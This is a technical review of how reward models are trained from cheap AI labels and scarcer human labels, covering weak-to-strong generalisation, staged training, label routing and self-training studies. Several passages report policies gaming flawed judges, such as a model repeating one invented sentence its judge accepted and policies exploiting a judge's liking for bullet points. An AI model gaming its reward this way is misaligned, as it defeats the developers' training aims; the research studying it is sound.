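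Results on reasoning tasks are less consistent. In *TTRL* (2025), training on majority-vote rewards worked nearly as well as training on correct answers. But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), when a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained this way on science questions, its rewards rose sharply and then it got worse. In both cases, the model being trained supplies the votes, so its errors can reinforce themselves. Yue and Vance prevented this by fixing the votes before training, and none of their 18 main runs collapsed.

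### Longer answers and separate reward models

The evidence covers only short factual answers and small models. Both lost categories come from PopQA, and the researchers wrote the questions about capitals themselves. They also tried open-ended requests, but the judges' mistaken rejections did not cluster in particular categories, so the researchers could not test the effect there. Category errors also spread in three smaller models, but more weakly.

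The finding that single-answer errors stay on their own questions also depends on a fairly strong drift penalty. Without the penalty, the policies changed 22% to 94% of their answers to new questions. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell from 75% to 39%. In another run without the penalty, a small Granite model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

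All the runs trained the policy directly on the judge's feedback, so they don't show what would happen with a separate reward model trained on the judge's labels. That model would generalise from the labels before the policy learned from it. It might not reproduce some isolated mistakes, but it could easily learn to give low scores to answers about former states.

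## Training on cheap labels first and expensive labels second

Staged training trains a model first on plentiful cheap labels, or on a surrogate task that needs no human labels, and then on a smaller number of expensive labels. This assumes that the model can learn the task from the cheap labels and that the expensive ones will correct the errors it learned in the first stage. When mixing AI and human labels did not help in their study of summaries, Lee and colleagues suggested using the two kinds of labels one after the other, but they did not test the idea.

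The usual loss gives some reason to think that a few expensive labels could be enough. It pushes the labelled winner's score up relative to the loser's with strength 1 − σ(d), where d is the winner's current lead. If training on cheap labels has left the winner three points behind, the strength is 0.95. If the winner is three points ahead, it is 0.05. Expensive labels therefore act mostly on comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. However, a small set may contain very few comparisons of the kind that needs correcting.

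Much of the research on this question grew out of an OpenAI project on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used small models to stand in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance with true labels could be recovered using weak labels. If the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong model reaches 70% with weak labels and 80% with true ones, it has recovered half the gap. On language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On the comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward models, strong models usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%, so weak labels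 alone left reward models well short of what they could do with better labels.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Developers can usually afford some good labels, so they must decide how many to buy. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested this with assumed prices of $1 for a true label and $0.10 for a weak one. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters produced the weak labels. The larger Llama-3 8B was trained on these and then on a separate set of true labels. The tasks were standard language benchmarks turned into two-way classification, such as judging whether a proposed continuation of a passage is the sensible one.

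The table shows the best split found for each budget, averaged over three tasks. The label counts are for the basic method and are calculated from the reported shares, which are rounded to the nearest tenth. The last two columns show variants of the basic method.

| Budget | Share of labels that are weak | Weak labels | True labels | Accuracy | With two examples in the prompt | With uncertainty sampling |
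|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 650 | 0 | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 1,217 | 135 | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 421 | 983 | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0 | 4,097 | 87% | 88% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind, and ten weak labels improve the model more than one true label. In the mixed regime, the developer can afford enough weak labels for the model to learn nearly all it can from them, so the rest of the money is better spent on true labels. In the quality-dominant regime, the developer can afford enough true labels to train the model almost fully, and weak labels aren't worth buying.

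The shares can be misleading because a true label costs ten times as much as a weak one. With a budget of $257, nine labels in ten are weak, so the average label costs 0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $1 = $0.19. That buys about 1,353 labels, of which 1,217 are weak and 135 are true, and the true labels account for more than half the spending. With a budget of $1,025, three labels in ten are weak, but they cost only $42, or 4% of the budget.

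The exact split between weak and true labels may not matter much near the boundary between regimes. On a budget of $1,025, the variant with uncertainty sampling did best when 90% of its labels were weak (about 4,855 weak and 539 true). It reached 82%, the same as the basic method did with 421 weak labels and 983 true ones.

Cutting the price of weak labels from ten cents each to one cent helped mainly on small budgets. It lowered the cost of reaching 70% from $65 to $17, but a variant with an extra term in its loss reached 76% for $257 and 82% for $1,025 at either price. One cent is closer than ten cents to the current price of an AI label relative to a human one, so these results suggest that further price cuts would help little except on the smallest budgets. When weak labels cost 50 cents, $257 was enough to reach only 63%, and with $1,025 it was best to buy only true labels.

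The budgets also leave out the cost of the 8,000 true labels per task used to train the weak model. At $1 each, these labels would cost more than the largest budget in the table. The results therefore apply best to a developer who already has a cheap labeller, such as a general-purpose judge.

### Prompts, uncertain items and larger models

Adding two labelled examples to every prompt raised accuracy by five points at $65 and by two at $1,025. It made little difference whether the examples had weak or true labels, in line with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022).

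Uncertainty sampling spends the expensive labels on items where the model, after training on weak labels, gives a probability closest to 50%. It gained two points at a budget of $257, which is small compared with the variation between runs, and nothing at the other budgets shown. It also delays training, because people can't start labelling until the model has finished training on the weak labels.

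Larger models needed fewer true labels. Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 true labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with the smallest training sets that OpenAI's service would accept, so weak labels were unnecessary. However, OpenAI had already fine-tuned that model, which may have made its knowledge easier to bring out. If the pattern continues, cheap labels will be less useful for strong models on tasks they already understand.

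These tasks all involve classification rather than reward modelling, and most have a clear right answer. Mallen and Belrose didn't optimise a policy against the trained classifiers, so their results don't show whether a policy would exploit the classifiers' errors. They also didn't compare staged training with training on both kinds of label at once. Lee and colleagues saw no improvement from combining AI and human labels in a single training set, and Banerjee and colleagues mostly got worse results, so the order could matter. But those studies used different tasks and labels, so a direct comparison would be needed to find out whether it does.

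### Starting a reward model on forum votes

Anthropic had tried staged training on reward models three years earlier. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called the method preference model pretraining. It adds a stage between a model's first training on text and its training on human comparisons, using judgements that people have already made in public:

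- On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, an answer with clearly more votes counts as better, with a bonus if the person who asked the question accepted it. This gave 5.8 million pairs.
- On Reddit, the comment with more votes counts as better, which gave 1.1 million pairs.
- On Wikipedia, the text of a section after an editor has reverted suspected vandalism counts as better than the vandalised text. This gave 1.4 million pairs.

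The researchers then fine-tuned the models on comparisons of summaries, a commonsense test and five sets of ethical questions. Models with more than about a billion parameters did significantly better with the extra stage when fine-tuned on only 500 pairs. With 5,000 pairs the benefit was smaller, and small models didn't seem to benefit even with 500. Votes on a cookery or programming question have little obvious connection with summary quality, so the models must have learned something fairly general from them.

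This fits the idea that cheap labels reduce the need for expensive ones. However, the researchers measured only how accurately the reward models predicted labels, and did not train policies with those models.

### Recognising answers from the same policy

A more recent method, policy discriminative learning (POLAR), replaces votes with a surrogate task that needs no judgement of quality. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the reward model first learns to tell whether two answers came from the same language model.

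To make a training example, a program takes a passage x and picks two models at random. One model continues the passage twice, giving a₁ and a₂. The other continues it once, giving b. The reward model takes the passage, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns a score. Training minimises

loss = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a₁ as the reference. It raises the score of a₂, which has the same source as a₁, above the score of b. The program has a record of which model wrote each text, so the labels are free and always correct, but they only show whether two texts share a source, which is not what a developer cares about.

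The link to quality comes from the formula for ideal training with a drift penalty, in which the trained policy is proportional to π · exp(r/β). Reversing it shows that, up to a constant for each question, the reward equals

r = β log( target policy / starting policy )

Dou and colleagues reason that a reward in effect describes a target policy, so a model that can measure how far a policy is from a target can supply a reward. This is a reason to try the surrogate task, but it doesn't guarantee that the task works, since a reward model may be able to tell two policies apart by style alone.

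People then supply the standard of quality. They rank three answers to each request, and the best one becomes the reference:

loss = −log σ( r(x, best, middle) − r(x, best, worst) )

The reward model learns to score the middle answer above the worst one. When it later trains a policy, it compares each of the policy's answers with a reference answer from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.

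The researchers, mostly from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, trained reward models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters on text from 184 policies, including 78 snapshots of a single model taken during its training. The larger reward model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of this text and then on 150,000 human-ranked examples.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the surrogate task's free labels took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, while training on the human rankings took eight GPU-hours. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, the surrogate stage cost about $320,000, not counting text generation. At the crowdwork rate of $1.30 per comparison, 150,000 items would cost $195,000. The human rankings presumably cost more, because each covered three answers and trained staff made them. Even so, the surrogate stage may not have been cheaper than the human-label stage,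 although a developer could reuse its result for many later tasks.

### Results with and without the surrogate stage

Dou and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick the second-best of three answers over the worst, given the best as a reference. The larger POLAR model was right 76.3% of the time on average, compared with 72.4% for Skywork-Reward-27B, an ordinary reward model almost four times its size. On science and technology questions, POLAR scored 81.0%, compared with 54.8% for the best ordinary model. The test favors POLAR, because the human rankings it was trained on had the same form. Ordinary reward models are not trained to use a reference, and the Skywork model did slightly worse when given one.

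The reinforcement learning results are more persuasive. The researchers trained four policies with each reward model and averaged each policy's scores on 20 benchmarks. POLAR-7B raised the average by 6 to 9 points, depending on the policy. The strongest alternative, the Qwen team's WorldPM-72B, raised it by 2 to 4 points.

WorldPM was itself trained in stages, first on 15 million comparisons from public forums and then on 100,000 from a curated dataset, much as Askell and colleagues had proposed. Comparing POLAR with WorldPM therefore suggests that recognising policies is a better surrogate task than predicting forum votes, although only POLAR was designed to use the reference answers.

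Dou and colleagues also trained some reward models without the surrogate stage, and others with neither that stage nor the reference answers. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on the comparison test and the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter policy that started at 56.5.

| Reward model in Dou and colleagues | Accuracy, 1.8B | Policy's score, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy's score, 7B |
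|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.0% | 62.6 | 76.3% | 63.2 |
| Without the surrogate stage | 72.6% | 59.5 | 76.5% | 60.8 |
| Without the surrogate stage or references | 63.3% | 57.6 | 70.8% | 59.7 |

At 7 billion parameters, the surrogate stage made no difference to accuracy but raised the policy's score by 2.4 points, so checking only accuracy would have missed the stage's benefit. Most of POLAR's lead in accuracy comes from the references, and most of its lead in policy training comes from the surrogate stage.

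The 2.4-point gain was spread unevenly across the 20 benchmarks. About 85% of it came from the seven that test general chat and following instructions. The gain was 1.4 points on mathematics and 0.4 on knowledge. Language models do most of the judging on the chat benchmarks, and they may give higher scores to answers that resemble those of the strong models that wrote the references. Part of the gain could therefore come from a closer match in style.

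Fine-tuning the policies to imitate the references directly left two of the three almost unchanged on average and raised the third by 1.3 points, compared with gains of about 6 to 7 points from reinforcement learning with POLAR. Sharma and colleagues found that imitating a strong model's answers worked as well as learning from its preferences. The POLAR comparison is evidence that their finding doesn't extend to every way of using strong answers.

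The number of human labels POLAR saves is less clear. Every version in the table used the same 150,000 rankings, so the experiment shows better results from a fixed number of labels but doesn't test whether fewer labels could give equal results. Dou and colleagues contrast their 150,000 examples with tens of millions for other methods, but they also say that the two Skywork models in the comparison were trained on only 80,000 pairs.

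### What carries over from the cheap stage

A model can gain from training on weak labels even when its own answers still contain their errors, as an experiment by Burns and colleagues shows. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations without changing the model. Averaged over several language tasks, a probe trained on true labels was 72% accurate on the original strong model and 78% accurate after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%, so the weak labels had closed 60% of the gap. They had evidently made the correct answers easier for a probe trained on true labels to read from the model's activations.

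*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly describes weak supervision of a reward model as drawing out features the strong model already has. This would explain why Mallen and Belrose found cheap labels less useful for larger models, whose knowledge is easier to draw out with a few true labels.

The features a model learns from cheap labels don't always help it learn from human ones. Askell and colleagues first trained reward models only to predict which forum answer had won. With very small sets of human comparisons, these models did better than models that had skipped this stage, but with larger sets they did worse. The problem went away when the models also learned to write the winning answer, word by word. The researchers suspect that a model trained only to pick winners relies on trivial features, such as length or the frequency of certain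 words, which don't help on other tasks.

An example from Dou and colleagues suggests that POLAR retains something of its surrogate task. The prompt asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference correctly answers three in one sentence. An identical answer scores 0.7, and a slight rewording scores −1.3. An answer that spells out the letters before correctly saying three scores −6.5, while a short wrong answer scores −9.5. The reward model ranks the correct answers above the wrong one, but the longer correct answer loses more than seven points for its form and scores only three points above the wrong answer. A policy trained on such scores would be under strong pressure to copy the reference's style. This is a single example, and the human rankings may be partly responsible.

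### When the cheap errors are systematic

Staged training is most useful when the expensive labels can undo the errors the model learned from the cheap ones, and some errors are much harder to undo than others. Burns and colleagues compared weak labels with the same overall accuracy but different kinds of error. The strong model became substantially more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the errors were easy to predict from features it had. When the mislabelled items were the longest ones, the model began to copy the errors much sooner than it copied a weak model's natural mistakes.

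In the most extreme version, the researchers wrote the weak model's verdict into each prompt, which made it trivial to copy. The strong model then recovered almost none of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. They warn that very capable models may be good at predicting human errors, in which case training on human labels could also teach them to copy those errors.

Askell and colleagues tested how hard it is to correct such errors in a later stage of training. They gave 676 symbols an arbitrary ranking and trained reward models to predict which of two symbols ranked higher. They first trained some of the models on a version of the ranking altered by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. The more swaps, the more comparisons from the correct ranking a model needed afterwards. With enough swaps, a model did worse than one trained only on the correct ranking.

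By a rough calculation, 10 swaps leave about 98% of all pairs in their original order, 160 leave about 77%, and 640 leave about 55%. If the errors were random, labels with 55% agreement would teach a model very little. But these errors were consistent, so the model learned a false ranking, which training on the correct labels had to undo before the model could learn the right one.

The same difficulty affected the forum data. Askell and colleagues got better results by dropping the detailed ranking of answers in the first stage, on cheap labels. They split each pair into two examples, in which the model only had to match the better answer with the word "good" and the worse one with "bad". This raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about five points with 500 human pairs and two points with 5,000. A coarse distinction is presumably easier to adapt than a full ranking that reflects what forum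 users like.

Errors that affect few items pose a different problem, because the expensive labels may miss them. Suppose that 1% of answers have some feature unrelated to quality, and that the cheap labels always rank those answers first. In a random pair, the feature makes the cheap label wrong about 1% of the time. The mixed regime at $257 has 135 true comparisons, of which only one or two would contradict the error, with a 26% chance that none would. Yet best-of-64 selection would find an answer with the feature 47% of the time. A set of 150,000 comparisons, as in POLAR, would contain about 1,500 contradictions. A developer with a small budget therefore has good reason to choose which comparisons people label instead of sampling them at random. Even then, fine-tuning can provably leave a cheap label's bias in place.

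*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies weak labels and data with systematic biases, such as a feature that accompanies the right answer in most groups but not all. Its remedy needs no expensive labels. After training on the weak labels, the strong model trains again on the items where it is most confident, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This seems useful where confidence reliably indicates correctness, but a reward model that has learned a consistent error may also be confident when it makes that error.

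A simpler precaution is to stop training on the cheap labels early. One proposed explanation for a strong model outperforming its labeller, listed in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), is that training stops early, before the model has fully learned the labeller's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from its mathematical bounds that the strong model should not train for too long on weak labels.

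It is hard to know when to stop training on the weak labels. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, accuracy often began to fall before the strong model had seen all the weak labels once, at least when it was much larger than the labeller. Stopping at the best moment, which they could identify only with true labels, recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap for reward models than not stopping early. On language tasks, it recovered about 15 points more than not stopping early and 10 points more than stopping according to the weak labels. Mallen and Belrose used weak labels to decide when to end the weak stage. A developer who plans to buy true labels anyway could set some aside for this decision, which might help more than training on all of them.

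### Newer tests and other datasets

*MemReward* (2026) reverses the usual order by using expensive labels to create cheap ones. It takes true rewards for 20% of a policy's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and trains a small network to predict rewards for the other answers from their similarity to the labelled ones. A policy with 3 billion parameters trained this way reached 97.3% of the performance it achieved with true rewards for every answer, and one with 1.5 billion reached 96.6%. These percentages include what the policies could do before any training, so they overstate how much of the improvement from training was kept. Policies trained on the same 20% of true rewards without the predictions did substantially worse, so the predicted rewards were useful.

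The most direct recent test of weak supervision for reward models is less encouraging. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models on half of a preference dataset, had them label the other half, and trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on those labels. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, and tested each reward model on its own dataset and on the other two of the same type.

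Reward models often did well on the dataset they were trained on but not on others. One Qwen model, trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, beat its labeller by 1.5 points on that data but by only 0.5 on another harmlessness dataset. Another, trained on a different dataset with a method that encourages confident predictions, did slightly worse than its labeller on Anthropic's data. The researchers suspect that training on weak labels replaces some of the strong model's general features with features specific to the dataset. If so, training on cheap labels first could remove some of the knowledge that later training on expensive labels is supposed to draw on.

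Their remedy resembles the drift penalty for policies. They keep a frozen copy of the strong model and add a penalty that grows with the distance between its internal activations and those of the model in training:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference in activations

λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one case, the penalty raised the reward model's lead over its labeller on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. It was the best method, or tied for best, in 41 of 60 comparisons, but a Qwen model trained with it on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, still scored 2.6 points below its much smaller labeller on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Le and colleagues did not follow the weak labels with a stage of training on true labels. Such a stage might have helped most if the true labels had come from the dataset where the reward model would be used.

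## Deciding which comparisons people should label

A small random set of human labels may contain almost no examples of the error it is supposed to correct, so it makes sense to choose carefully which comparisons people label. Two systems from 2025 do this. HyPER assigns each comparison in a dataset to either people or a language model. Skywork-Reward-V2 uses a small human-verified set to find where its reward model fails and to guide language models as they label a much larger pool.

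### Routing comparisons to people or to a judge

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed HyPER using MultiPref, a new dataset in which more than 10,000 comparisons have labels from both people and GPT-4. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each comparison has four human labels, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

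With both kinds of label available, the researchers could build any mixture and see what reward model it produced. There are far too many mixtures to try them all, so HyPER learns to predict the results. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a post about the same work, describes the steps:

1. The researchers build a number of mixtures, train a reward model on each, and test it on RewardBench.
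2. They describe each mixture by counting the human-labelled comparisons that have certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar answers.
3. They fit a quadratic regression that predicts the RewardBench score from these counts.
4. They simulate many more mixtures, predict each one's score without training anything, and choose the mixture with the highest prediction.

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, of which 400 have moderately complex prompts. Let m be the number of these that go to people and o the number of other comparisons that do, both in hundreds. With made-up coefficients, the prediction might be

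score = 70 + 2m − 0.25m² + 0.4o − 0.1o²

Using only the judge's labels would give a score of 70, and using only human labels would give 72.8. The best mixture has people label all 400 comparisons with moderately complex prompts and 200 of the others, for a score of 74.4. Having people label 600 comparisons chosen at random would give about 73.5. The squared terms allow extra human labels to become less useful or even harmful, as they do here after the first 200 of the other comparisons.

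In the real experiments, the chosen mixtures beat either source alone by 7% to 13% on RewardBench and by 2% to 3% in best-of-n selection. Best-of-n is the fairer test, because the router chose its mixtures to maximise RewardBench scores. Miranda reports that a mixture with human labels for about 37% of MultiPref outperformed human labels for all of it, with similar patterns on other datasets.

At $1.30 per human label and $0.01 per AI label, labeling each MultiPref comparison once would cost about $13,600 if people labeled them all and $5,100 if people labeled 37% and AI labeled the rest. These figures exclude the cost of building the router, which needed both human and AI labels throughout. A developer could spread that cost over several projects, since the gains also appeared on datasets not used to build the router.

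Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that a judge can already handle simple prompts, while the most complex ones may be just as hard for people. Lee and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues did not choose comparisons for human labelling in this way, which may also help explain why they gained little from mixing human and AI labels.

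The router also depends on which people provide the human labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators' preferences diverge on about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts disagree substantially on individual comparisons, even though both groups rank the dataset's six language models in the same order. A reward model learns from the individual comparisons, so the best mixture for one group's labels may not be the best for the other's.

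### A small verified set and a very large pool

Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward-V2 from 40 million existing comparisons in more than 40 public sources. Most already had labels, often from language models, but nobody knew which labels to trust. The researchers worked in two stages, and people took part only in the first.

For each comparison in the first stage, language models described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what qualities the user wanted, and how to judge that pair. People then checked the label. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Their labels formed the "gold" set, and labels from language models formed the "silver" set.

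The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with three steps:

1. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set.
2. They searched the unverified pool for comparisons similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. A group of language models voted on the new comparisons, with similar gold examples in the prompt.

The number of similar comparisons to retrieve depends on p, the probability the reward model assigns to the human-verified winner. If p is at most 0.5, the number is eight. Otherwise, it is 8(1 − p), rounded up. For example, a gold comparison leads to eight new ones when p = 0.3, four when p = 0.6, and one when p = 0.95.

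In the second stage, the researchers trained another reward model on the gold set alone. They kept an existing label only if this gold model agreed with it and either the best first-stage reward model or the language models also agreed.

| Part of the Skywork pipeline | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Seed set | 80,000 |
| First stage | Under 1 million |
| Fully verified by people | Under 500,000 |
| Second stage, without people | About 39 million |
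| Kept for the final reward models | 26 million |
| Discarded | 14 million |

People may have verified far fewer than 500,000 comparisons. A team of fewer than 20 produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, though some of the authors labelled without pay.

The largest final reward model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An experimental version of the new model, also trained on discarded comparisons with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6. The language models that did the labelling averaged 86.0 when they voted as a group. As a group, they did better than the experimental model on the two benchmarks that focus on objective correctness and worse on the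 other five.

### What human verification added

Liu and colleagues also repeated the first stage without human guidance. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the seed set and on everything collected by the eighth round.

| Treatment of the comparisons | Seed set | Eighth round |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model | 71.0 | 74.2 |
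| The same, plus discarded comparisons reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus discarded comparisons reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding unfiltered data helped only slightly, and a further 12 million unfiltered comparisons left the reward model no better than one trained on the seed set. Training on about 290,000 filtered comparisons was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The results for the version without people may be inflated, because it used the comparisons that the human-guided search had collected.

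Reversing discarded labels helps only if most of them were wrong. People agreed with 92% of the reversals that the two Skywork reward models made together, but with only 60% of those made by two older reward models. At 60%, reversed labels are not much better than random ones. This probably explains why reversal added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it.

A separate test within the first round measured how much each component contributed. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human verification raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points.

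Much of the benefit of human verification came from the procedure people followed. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also saw descriptions of the task and the user's needs, and to 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search and other tools. A developer who pays for quick human labels may therefore get little of this benefit.

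The researchers also compared fresh labels with the gold ones. People without language-model tools matched 81% of the gold labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Unguided language models matched 75% and 63%, while language models with human guidance and gold examples matched 93% and 84%. The comparison somewhat favours the guided models, because the people who made the gold labels had also used language models. For the same reason, these results don't show what people could have achieved on their own.

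### Errors the labeller is sure of

An older approach avoids further human labels. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on a small labelled set, then used it to assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to the remaining comparisons. They added only the comparisons whose pseudo-labels the model gave a probability of at least 0.8 to the labelled set, trained again, and repeated the process.

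The experiments used about 700,000 public comparisons. With labels for one sixteenth of the data, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 68.8 on RewardBench. Three rounds of self-training raised its score to 84.2, close to the 86.2 of a model trained on all the labels. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, which started with a quarter of the labels, improved from 52.4 to 62.5, compared with 65.8 when trained on all of them. Self-training can apparently recover much of the performance lost to missing labels, at least when the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same sources.

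However, a confidence threshold doesn't remove wrong labels that the reward model gives with high confidence. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour answers that sound confident, and it labels 1,000 comparisons. If the worse answer sounds more confident in 100 of them, the model labels all 100 wrongly with high confidence, and the threshold keeps those labels.

| Comparisons in the example | Number | Wrong labels | Kept by the threshold | Wrong labels kept |
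|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reward model sure | 600 | 30 | 600 | 30 |
| Ordinary, reward model unsure | 300 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse answer sounds confident | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 235 | 700 | 130 |

The filter reduces the error rate from 23.5% to 18.6%, but the share of errors that are systematic rises from 43% to 77%. The next reward model will learn these systematic errors from a dataset with fewer other mistakes. Raising the threshold would not help if the reward model assigns higher confidence to the comparisons with systematic errors than to ordinary ones.

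Checking the reward model's calibration may not reveal the problem either. In the example, 81% of the labels it is sure about are correct, so an average confidence of 81% would look perfectly calibrated, even though one group of labels is always wrong. He and colleagues found that self-training improved their Gemma model's calibration, but they measured it across all comparisons together. They acknowledge that wrong pseudo-labels can spread through later rounds, and argue that the threshold substantially reduces this risk, which seems right for low-confidence errors.

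In their results, self-training may have preserved an error. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the Gemma model scored 36.0% after training on a quarter of the labels, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and self-training left it at 35.7%. The researchers attribute the low scores to a conflict between the ordinary chat comparisons, which favour longer answers, and the difficult ones, which favour shorter answers. Training on all the labels gave only 37.5%, so the model probably learned much of the error from the labels. Self-training did raise the larger Llama model's score from 40.8% to 59.2%, so it doesn't preserve every weakness.

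The Skywork method can catch confident errors because it compares the reward model's prediction with a human-verified label. If the model assigns high probability to the wrong answer, p, the probability it assigns to the correct one, is close to zero, and the search retrieves the maximum of eight similar comparisons. Self-training with a confidence threshold would accept the same prediction as a reliable label, and uncertainty sampling would not select it for human labeling. The Skywork method loses this advantage if the gold set contains no example of the error, or if the people who checked the set made the same mistake.

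Another option is to choose comparisons for their variety, regardless of confidence. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) represented each candidate as a point based on a language model's internal activations. They then chose a set so that every candidate was close to a chosen one. GPT, rather than a person, labelled the chosen comparisons, and a small evaluator trained on its 1,700 labels then labelled about nine times as many comparisons.

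A policy trained on the evaluator's labels gained just over 1% on two benchmarks, while one trained directly on the expert's answers gained less than 0.1%. Choosing varied items instead of random ones added only 0.3 to 0.6 points. This method may show the expert some confident errors, but it doesn't target them as the Skywork search does.

### Whether benchmark gains reach the policy

HyPER and Skywork-Reward-V2 measure the quality of labels mainly by training a reward model on them and testing it on benchmarks. The scores also depend on how closely the labels resemble the benchmark's own. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets. A set of 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena gave the highest score on a test of human preferences that also came from Chatbot Arena, but the model trained on them averaged only 61.7 across all seven benchmarks,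 compared with 69.4 for the best dataset.

Liu and colleagues also used four reward models to train two policies. The table compares the reward models' average benchmark scores with the policies' average scores on four tests of instruction following and chat.

| Reward model in Liu and colleagues | Reward model's score | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning only | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
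| Older Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, 27 billion | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policies, reward models that scored higher on the benchmarks led to better results. This is encouraging, but the four reward models come from one developer and differ in size and starting model as well as labels. The researchers didn't train a policy with a reward model from the version without people, so the results don't show how much of the policies' improvement came from human verification.

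A larger study found a weaker connection. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-16 selection. The researchers then used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. Very low scores predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

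Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved policies that came from a different starting model. Performance also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. But the Qwen-based Skywork reward model clearly improved the Llama policy, so a different starting model isn't always a problem. Malik and colleagues reported the best version of each policy during training, so their results give little evidence about which reward models would withstand longer optimisation.

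*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason for the mismatch. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, and these may differ substantially from the answers in a benchmark.

Judges with similar benchmark scores can have very different effects on the policies trained with them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

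The judges differed in how often they gave sound reasons for correct verdicts. One judge correctly chose a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation had gone badly, but chose it because it used bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro compared each judge's reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A policy can exploit a judge's preference for bullet points even if that preference led to the right verdict on every benchmark question.

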